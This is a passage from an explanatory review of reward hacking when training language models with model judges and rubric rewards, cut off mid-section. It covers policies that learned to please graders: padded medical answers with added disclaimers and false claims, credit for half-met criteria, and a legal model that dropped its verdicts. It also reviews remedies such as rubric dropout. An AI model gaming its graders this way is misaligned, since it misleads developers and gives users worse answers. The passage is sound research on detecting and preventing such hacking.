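| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B before training | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| SimpleQA | Mixed rewards | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B before training | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| HotpotQA | Mixed rewards | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA only | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Replies from the two models that had not learned the style gained between 7 and 17 points. Replies from the model that had learned it lost up to 5 points in three of the four comparisons. Su concludes that this model had already learned nearly the best possible style for this judge, so any change lowered its score. The first SimpleQA comparison doesn't fit that explanation, because GPT-4o's reformatting raised the model's score by 10 points, nearly as much as it raised the others' scores.

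Training raised the SimpleQA score by 26 points, while reformatting the untrained model's replies raised it by 12 to 15, so formatting in general may account for about half of the gain from training. The rest could come from the particular style the policy learned, including its invented context, or from something else.

Another weakness is that the reformatting models can answer many of the questions themselves, so either one could have corrected a wrong reply while rearranging it, despite the instruction to leave the answer alone. The second model produced larger gains for the two unaffected policies, which could mean that it formatted replies better or corrected more of them. Searching the reformatted replies for the reference answers would have helped to settle this, but Su reports no such search.

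### Replacing the judge

Su then replaced the original grading prompt, which was long and had worked examples and detailed rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt. The judge now checks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.5 to 0. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again.

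This is encouraging, but it was not a controlled test. The prompt and the temperature changed together, and the later runs used other models, data and prompts. The original failure was also rare. If the new judge were no better and each run had a 1 in 16 chance of failing, 16 more runs would still have a 36% chance of showing no failure. A fair test would repeat the Qwen3-4B run on HotpotQA several times with each judge.

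The project now uses the new judge for both training and evaluation. If a policy finds a style that this judge overrates, the evaluation scores will rise too.

### New questions, same judge

One of the two policies cut its replies to a few words, while the other made them longer and more elaborate. A developer monitoring reply length would probably have investigated the first run quickly, but might have taken the second policy's longer replies for more careful ones. A length penalty would have discouraged the second policy's style but encouraged the first policy to stop even sooner.

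In both cases, the judge's mistakes carried over to questions outside the training set, because the policy had learned a kind of reply that the judge accepted for almost any question. After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested their policy on 5,000 questions it had not been trained on, and the judge still marked about 90% of its answers correct. SimpleQA was a different dataset from the one used in training, and GPT-4o's grades on it still showed a large improvement.

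A run by Huang and colleagues shows what a separate grader adds. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on mathematics problems. A rule-based check graded each reply first, then a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with the reference answer reconsidered the rejected replies. The team had fine-tuned this small model on grading examples, which raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. The separate grader was GPT-4o, which graded replies to 1,000 of the training questions at every saved point in training. Its grades did not affect the policy.

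After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had begun to output a single opening bracket or long stretches of gibberish. GPT-4o was grading answers to training questions, so using a different grader was enough to expose the failure, without new questions. The policy's best benchmark average, from before the collapse, was 55.6%, slightly above the 55.0% from training with the rule-based check alone. As in the PURE runs, reporting only the best result would have hidden the collapse.

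The same small model without fine-tuning caused no such collapse, although it graded less accurately. In a direct test, it accepted 24% of the empty symbols, so it did have the weakness, but Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was not strong enough to exploit it.

GPT-4o was a useful check here even though it accepted one of the empty replies 53.6% of the time in tests by Zhao and colleagues. An outside grader can make mistakes and still be useful, as long as it doesn't accept the particular replies that the policy has learned to give. In Su's run, GPT-4o was the training judge, so its grades on new questions could not provide an outside check.

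Switching to another company's model may not solve the problem either. The openings that the Qwen judge rewarded also misled judges from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, though at very different rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. Searching for the reference answer is a much cruder check than using any of these judges, but headings and opening phrases don't affect it.

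## Rubric rewards that credit partial answers

Searching a reply for the reference answer works only when there is one. A parent asking about a baby's fever could get many acceptable answers, and for questions like this developers increasingly grade with rubrics, each written for one particular prompt. A judge model marks every criterion as met or not met, and the usual reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria.

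If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and the last, its reward is 0.7. This partial credit lets the policy learn from answers that are only partly right. Rubrics also looked like a defence against reward hacking, since a judge with a specific list of criteria should be less swayed by style. An earlier study, *Chasing the Tail*, reported that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced overoptimisation.

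Partial credit can go wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or because the criteria leave out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed their training runs to tell these two problems apart.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of machine-written rubrics. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt. For each subject, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. All four runs otherwise used the same training settings.

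A reference panel of three more models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the policy's answers to 300 evaluation prompts with the same rubrics and instructions. The panel's grades did not affect training. Before training, the team had compared both training judges with the panel on answers from the untrained policy, and with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers.

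| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with the panel | Credits a criterion that the panel rejects | Match with human experts (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 80.1 |

The last column averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on this measure, so they matched the experts better than GPT-4o-mini did, but hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel is therefore a useful check on the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but when it disagrees with the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it is harder to tell which is wrong.

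### How much of the new credit is real

To follow the judge's mistakes during training, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). They define

exploitation rate = newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / all newly credited criteria.

Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria of equal weight. At one checkpoint the training judge credits 8 of them, and the panel agrees with all 8. At the next checkpoint the judge credits 12, because the new answer loses one of the old credits and gains five. If the panel rejects three of those five, the exploitation rate is 60%. The training reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.60, but the panel's score has risen only from 0.40 to 0.45.

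With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's reward gain was credit for criteria its answers didn't meet. As with the judges that accepted empty replies, the problem barely showed in the test on ordinary answers, where GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about one medical criterion in ten.

Answers can improve even when the exploitation rate is high, because some of the new credit is deserved. The panel's score for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. The panel's medical score peaked at about the same time as the self-internalisation gap, a diagnostic computed from the policy's own probabilities.

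Results were similar on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The policy started at 21.4%. With the weak judge, it peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. (The paper puts this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores it lists give 19%.) With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still almost as high at step 450. So by rubric grading, the weak-judge policy was overoptimised but still clearly better than the starting model.

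The problem persisted in larger policies. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies earned higher scores from the panel throughout.

### Credit for half a criterion

The team collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 described in one sentence what the judge had failed to enforce, without mentioning the topic, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table illustrates the types with an invented question from someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants to take ibuprofen for a headache.

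| Type of failure | The criterion asks the answer to | The answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met: a missing condition | advise against ibuprofen and tell the user to check any other painkiller with a pharmacist | advises against ibuprofen |
| Partly met: an incomplete list | list at least three warning signs of bleeding | lists two |
| Implied content: an inferred statement | say that paracetamol is the usual alternative | says that safer painkillers exist |
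| Implied content: missing support | recommend an extra blood test and explain why | recommends the test |
| Loose matching: a different concept | name stomach bleeding as a risk | names an upset stomach |
| Loose matching: the right topic only | give the maximum daily dose of paracetamol | says to be careful with the dose |

Criteria that were only partly met made up 36.0% of the cases, or about 19,000. The grading instructions required the judge to return "false" if any part of a criterion was missing, so their wording did not allow partial credit.

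In five of the six rows, the answer leaves out something the criterion asked for. Each omission concerns a single criterion, in an answer that may be long and cover much else, so it is harder to notice than the bare opening lines that misled judges given a reference answer.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested whether the credit depends on the required content at all. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion during training, deleting everything that met the criterion and leaving only general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the two judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore removed only 11 percentage points more of the credits than deleting the general remarks. The figures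 depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 deleted the text. Some answers may also have lacked the required content from the start, in which case there was nothing to delete and the original credit was already a mistake.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

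A single credit like this can reverse an update. Suppose four answers deserve rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, and the first two are better because they ask for the location. The mean is 0.55, so training makes those two more likely. If the judge wrongly adds 0.2 to the third answer's reward for the same criterion, its reward becomes 0.7 and the mean becomes 0.6. Training now makes only the third answer more likely, because the first two are no longer above the mean.

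Fan and Yoon saw the training reward rise while a panel of three stronger judges lowered its scores, with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as the training judge. To fix this, they had the judge rate three things for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest rating counts. Leaving these checks out of their full method lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hard part of HealthBench from 13.0% to 11.8%, though this is a small difference between single runs.

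Unlike the experiments above, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) controlled the judge's flaw by planting it. The researchers gave each answer an ordinary judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if it showed a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of four features on two datasets. In six of the eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. The hacking began between steps 68 and 478, and tended to start earlier when the feature already correlated with good answers.

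The drop in performance could be large. Training on HealthBench conversations raised the model's score on that test from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. In the remaining two runs, the policy never exploited the flaw, probably because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

### Fuller answers that are worse

Mahmoud and colleagues found much less exploitation with the strong judge. They then compared the policy from the strong-judge medical run with the untrained model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel of models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%.

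The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
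| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained policy's answers became worse because of the padding, digressions and false statements they added. They grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and even judges who thought them worse overall agreed that they were more complete. This result doesn't fit the idea that reward hacking means leaving things out. On a check for missing items, these answers would have scored higher than the originals.

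The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. All three judges gave the trained policy a higher mark for completeness and a lower one for overall quality. But their instructions were to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. Judges without those instructions might have rated the long answers higher. The result was also much closer on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric chose the untrained model 407 times and the trained one 311 times, among the 718 conversations where both kinds of judging produced a winner.

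A stronger training judge reduced the loss of quality but did not prevent it. In the medical runs, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong judge, on what appear to be GPT-5.4's ratings alone. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the strong-judge science run, the best of the four, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

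### What the criteria pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the reason in the rubrics. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Inclusion-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, and absence-based criteria reward it for being free of errors or unwanted content. The last two columns show how much of each kind the policy satisfied before and after the strong-judge run.

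| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Inclusion: lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Inclusion: style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Inclusion: gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Inclusion: mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence: avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
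| Absence: contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Inclusion-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest in neither class. Over the run, the share of inclusion-based criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without knowing anything about the case. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. The criteria from HealthBench's physicians were somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on absence, which may be one reason the decline there was milder.

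*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints a rubric from the same collection that requires far more than the question does. The question is about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. One sentence could answer it by saying that most are between one and four years old. The rubric has 16 criteria, which require, among other things, two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a titled section on the upper age limit, and a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Only two criteria require a brief answer that keeps to the age range.

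Rubric scoring favours long answers even when the rubric penalises errors. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that reward including a particular item and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers four items scores 0.5, while a long answer that covers seven items but contains a false statement scores 0.7. Further false statements don't lower the long answer's score, because it has already failed the accuracy criterion.

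The team's counts of factual claims fit this account. When the policy met more inclusion-based criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the proportion of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the answers may contain more errors mainly because they make more claims overall.

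Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge limits to their evidence. They use a panel of models as their reference, and these models could miss the same errors as the training judges. They trained each configuration only once. They also found only a correlation between the make-up of the rubrics and the decline in quality, and they suggest testing this link by changing the rubrics.

### Missing criteria or a faulty sum

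*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports experiments of that kind and offers a rival explanation. It attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by earning points elsewhere. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical prompts, with three random seeds for each reward, and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

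| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with triple weight for critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
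| One rewritten group for the whole rubric | 33.5 | 36.9 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by more than 5 points while appropriateness fell to less than half its starting level. The trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. In another case, the answer did include the advice to call an ambulance, but only after 2,165 characters, so a worried reader may never reach it.

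Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and asking the judge for one overall score from the same list recovered 10.7. Scale AI's *rubrics as rewards* describes earlier tests in which a single overall score was also consistently more effective than adding up the criteria.

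The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to test what the weighted sum rewards. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, no more than paraphrasing the answer changed it. A policy trained on this reward can leave out the most important advice and lose little reward, as long as it names enough other items.

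The sum is clearly part of the problem, but the table suggests it isn't the whole problem. Every alternative left appropriateness at least 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to ProRubric still adding up its groups, but that can't be the whole reason, because the version with a single group has nothing to add up and did no better. The content of the criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues prefer as an explanation, could account for much of the rest.

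Outside medicine the results vary. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, and rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing. Judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained policy's writing. In science they disagreed. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it reached a stable verdict, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 1%. A single judge's verdict on whether longer science answers are better therefore mostly reflects that judge's preferences.

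*V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, penalizes errors more heavily. Some of its criteria describe pitfalls, and a confirmed violation of one cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. Under this rule, the long answer with a false statement in the ten-criterion example would score 0 instead of 0.7.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues change which criteria count, but keep the criteria themselves and the way they are summed. They reason that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. An answer that opens with a bulleted summary can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt at every step, so training keeps rewarding the habit.

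In their main medical run, which used no remedy, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to 1,000 conversations from the hard part of HealthBench. Claude costs 20 times as much to run, so they used it only as a reference, not as the training judge. Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

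With rubric dropout, training hides a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria at every step and computes

reward = weight of the criteria kept and met / weight of the criteria kept.

At f = 50%, the method keeps 15 of a rubric's 30 criteria and draws a different 15 at the next step. It always keeps at least three. It uses the same selection for all answers to a prompt, because otherwise an answer could score higher just by drawing easier criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grading.

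Dropout doesn't change the average direction of training. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an answer's expected advantage shrinks by the factor 1 − f, the same for every answer. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × the sum over criteria of (w × δ)²,

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the answer's result on it minus the group's average. Suppose an answer's whole advantage of 1 comes from one criterion. At f = 50%, the expected advantage is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the noise is also 0.5. If the same advantage comes in equal parts from ten criteria, the noise is only 0.16. Broad improvements thus get a steadier signal than tricks aimed at a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven mechanism. It also has an obvious gap, since a template that satisfies ten generic criteria at once would look like a broad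 improvement.

The table shows the 8-billion-parameter runs. In the science runs, models trained on RubricHub's science prompts and were tested on ResearchQA, a set of questions about research fields. "Overcredited" is the share of test criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Subject | Criteria hidden | Best reference score | Reference score, steps 400–600 | Overcredited, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
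|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 98.0% |
| Medicine | 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 97.8% |
| Medicine | 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 97.6% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% | 94.8% |
| Science | 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% | 96.3% |
| Science | 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% | 95.7% |

Without dropout, the late reference score in medicine was 3.0 points below its peak. Hiding half the criteria recovered about two of those points in medicine, and 7 of the 17 points lost in science. The policies still hacked the reward, but more slowly. By step 600, the science score had fallen 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, presumably because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task. The training reward was nearly the same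 in every medical run, so a developer could not have used it to tell which policy was better.

The peaks barely differ either. Stopping the ordinary medical run at step 240 would have given a better model than dropout produced in the later steps. Dropout is therefore most useful to a team that has no reference judge to find the peak.

The smaller gains could also be due to chance. Nearly every setting had a single run, but the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half the criteria hidden. One run averaged 26.2% in the late steps and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3.1-point difference between two runs of the same recipe is larger than the medical gain at 8 billion parameters. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

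Many rubrics state the same requirement several times, which weakens the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and training hides each independently with 50% probability, it hides all three together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a unit, so all three are hidden together 50% of the time. The team reports that block dropout improved the late reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where block dropout also had two runs. Comparing the other pair of runs gives a loss of 1.1 points instead.

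Late in the science run without dropout, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer had grown so long that it hit the length limit before finishing.

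## A legal model that sounds expert and avoids the verdict

A length limit also matters in a training run where the model leaves out the verdict. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 16 tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. Each problem describes a situation and asks a yes-or-no question with a known answer, such as whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. They prompted the model to end every reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

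### A reward for legal style

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately used a reward that measures only style:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words.

Each quantity is how many standard deviations the reply's count is above or below the untrained model's average, capped at 3 in either direction. Across 24 replies, the untrained model averaged 0.25 citations, 0.29 legal terms and 108 words per reply. The standard deviation of length was about 67 words, so each extra word added about 0.0045 to the reward.

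One question was about a severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract valid if one part is unenforceable. The untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes". The trained model explained the clause in 203 words but gave no verdict. Neither reply contained a citation or a legal term, but the trained model's 201 extra words added about 0.9 to its reward.

The reward ignores whether a verdict is right, so the model had no reason to avoid giving one in case it was wrong. Sahoo and Shenk prove that a policy that never gives a verdict earns at least as much reward as any other policy whose replies are equally long and lawyerly. But adding "Answer: Yes" to the same text wouldn't lower the reward, and would make the reply two words longer. The proof shows that the model had no incentive to keep the verdict, but not that it had an incentive to drop it.

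The more likely cause is the limit of 256 tokens per reply, or about 193 words of the trained model's prose. The length term rewarded longer replies up to about 308 words, and longer replies also had room for more citations and legal terms. The average reply grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training. Since the verdict had to come last, the limit would cut it off in any reply that ran too long. Sahoo and Shenk had called the failure strategic in an earlier abstract, but they acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish truncation from a learned tendency to avoid a verdict, and that running the trained model with a higher limit would do so.

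### 320 questions before and after training

The main test used 20 new questions from each task. The counts in the first three rows follow from the published rates.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong verdicts | 128 | 12 |
| No verdict | 32 | 285 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

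Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Replies with no verdict were counted as wrong. The trained model gave only 12 incorrect verdicts in all, so at least 129 of the 141 replies had no verdict.

When the trained model gave a verdict, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. Sahoo and Shenk treat this as weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. With only 35 verdicts, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 79%. On a separate set of 84 questions, its accuracy when it gave a verdict fell from 54.2% to 20%, or one right verdict out of five.

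The decline began early. Sahoo and Shenk tested three checkpoints from the first tenth of the 476-step run on the set of 84 questions:

| Step | Style reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

The number of correct verdicts fell from 42 to 37 to 28. The first drop is small enough to be noise, and the reward hardly changed during it. The counts show no initial improvement, although three checkpoints could miss a short one. The KL penalty was negligible next to the gain in reward. At step 45 the logged divergence was 0.007, which at a weight of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 0.0001, while the reward had risen by 0.26 since step 15.

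### When abstaining pays

During training, Sahoo and Shenk also logged a signed score, which had no influence on the model. It gives +1 for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If the model has a chance p of being right, a verdict earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is positive only when p is above 0.5, so below a 50% chance of being right, abstaining scores higher. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, derive the same threshold for models trained on this score. If a wrong verdict costs λ points instead of 1, the break-even chance is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 3 puts it at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which recommends stating such thresholds in test instructions, prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects it to 3.)

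The collapse nearly disappears under the signed score. The untrained model averages (160 − 128)/320 = 0.10, and the trained model averages (23 − 12)/320 = 0.03. If the penalty for each wrong verdict is 3 instead of 1, the averages are −0.70 and −0.04, so the trained model is well ahead. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.2. The untrained model did little better than a coin flip, so most of the verdicts that training removed had little value.

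Whether a missing verdict should count as an error therefore depends partly on how much harm a wrong one could do, which in legal advice can be a lot. Abstaining is also right when the documents don't contain the answer, and *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues) includes such cases in its training data for legal reward models. But every question here had a known answer, and the prompt required one. The best models scored above 88% on LegalBench in October 2026, though on a wider range of tasks (Vals AI, *LegalBench*, 2026).

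The untrained model's poor accuracy may also be partly due to the set-up, which switched off its reasoning mode and kept replies short. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, tested the same untrained model on two of the same tasks. They measured 59.6% accuracy on New York judicial ethics, close to Sahoo and Shenk's 60%, but 87.3% on legal reasoning about causality, where Sahoo and Shenk found 30%.

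### Caution or silence

A useful abstention tells the reader that the model is unsure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) shows that the same base model can learn to do this with a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an open statement of uncertainty. The trained model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a harder science test, while losing less than 15% of its accuracy in relative terms. By a break-even calculation, it should have declined every question, because admitting uncertainty always earned full reward. The calculation gives the best policy for a score, but training may not reach that policy.

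The severability reply expresses no doubt, so a reader could take it for a complete answer and not notice at first that it contains no yes or no. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores an exact "IDK" as zero but counts an empty or cut-off reply as an error. Under that rule, most of the 285 missing verdicts would probably be errors.

A cautious model would also abstain mainly where it is likely to be wrong, but the results for individual tasks show no such pattern. One task asks whether a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states. The untrained model got 85% of these questions right, but the trained one gave a verdict on only 10%. On the causality task, the untrained model got 30% right, and the trained one gave a verdict on 30%. If the trained model had matched the untrained model's accuracy on each task, it would have got 20 or 21 of its 35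 verdicts right. It got 23, and the difference is too small to suggest that it gave verdicts mainly on the questions it was more likely to get right.

Sahoo and Shenk used one base model, one random seed and one set of weights, so the size of the effect could easily differ in other setups. Performance fell on all 16 tasks, but the tasks shared the same token limit and instruction to put the verdict last, so the results aren't 16 independent confirmations.

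Other models have also learned to abstain as a reward hack, but for a different reason. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) covers training that rewards a model for stating how confident it is. Some versions of this reward can give a higher score to a wrong answer with suitably low confidence than to an honest attempt. Qwen3-4B and a small Gemma 4 model learned to get the higher score by abstaining, which counted as a wrong answer.

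### Three measures of the divergence

Sahoo and Shenk track the run with a rolling correlation, a regret gap and a style score.

The rolling correlation is the Pearson correlation between the style reward and the signed score over a moving window of 128. A value near 1 means that replies with more reward also tend to be right, and a value near 0 means that the reward doesn't track correctness. The correlation hovered around zero during the run and ended at −0.020. In the three-answer example it started at 0.67 and then fell, so a developer could have watched the reward stop working. Because the reward never tracked correctness in this run, the run arguably fails Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy.

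That makes the correlation most useful at the start, when a developer can compute it from the untrained model's replies and reject the reward. It is less informative late in training, when nine in ten replies have no verdict and a signed score of exactly 0. In a window of 128 replies, all the variation in the score then comes from about 14 of them.

The regret gap measures how much reward the policy has gained without a matching gain in correctness:

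regret gap = gain in style reward − α × gain in signed score.

The constant α converts points of signed score into points of style reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of the run, assuming that the two rise together then. But the first tenth covers all three early checkpoints, when accuracy was already falling as the reward rose. They don't report α's value, but if it came out negative, a later fall in the signed score would shrink the gap when it should widen it. The gap reached about 2 at times and ended at 1.1. An earlier paper led by Sahoo, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), avoids α by dividing each reward by its starting value, but that would be unstable here because the signed score starts close to zero.

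Sahoo and Shenk's style score, the Confidence Theater Score, combines the three counts into a number between 0 and 1 meant to show how lawyerly a reply looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98. They acknowledge that it mostly measures length, and one more citation raises it no more than one or two extra words do. The printed formula also measures length from a baseline of about 11 words, a tenth of the untrained average, so an ordinary 107-word reply with no citations already scores 0.90. The score had little room to rise, and by the end nearly every reply was at the top. Because it uses the same three features as the reward, it would have risen in any successful run, whether or not accuracy fell.

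### Changing the reward

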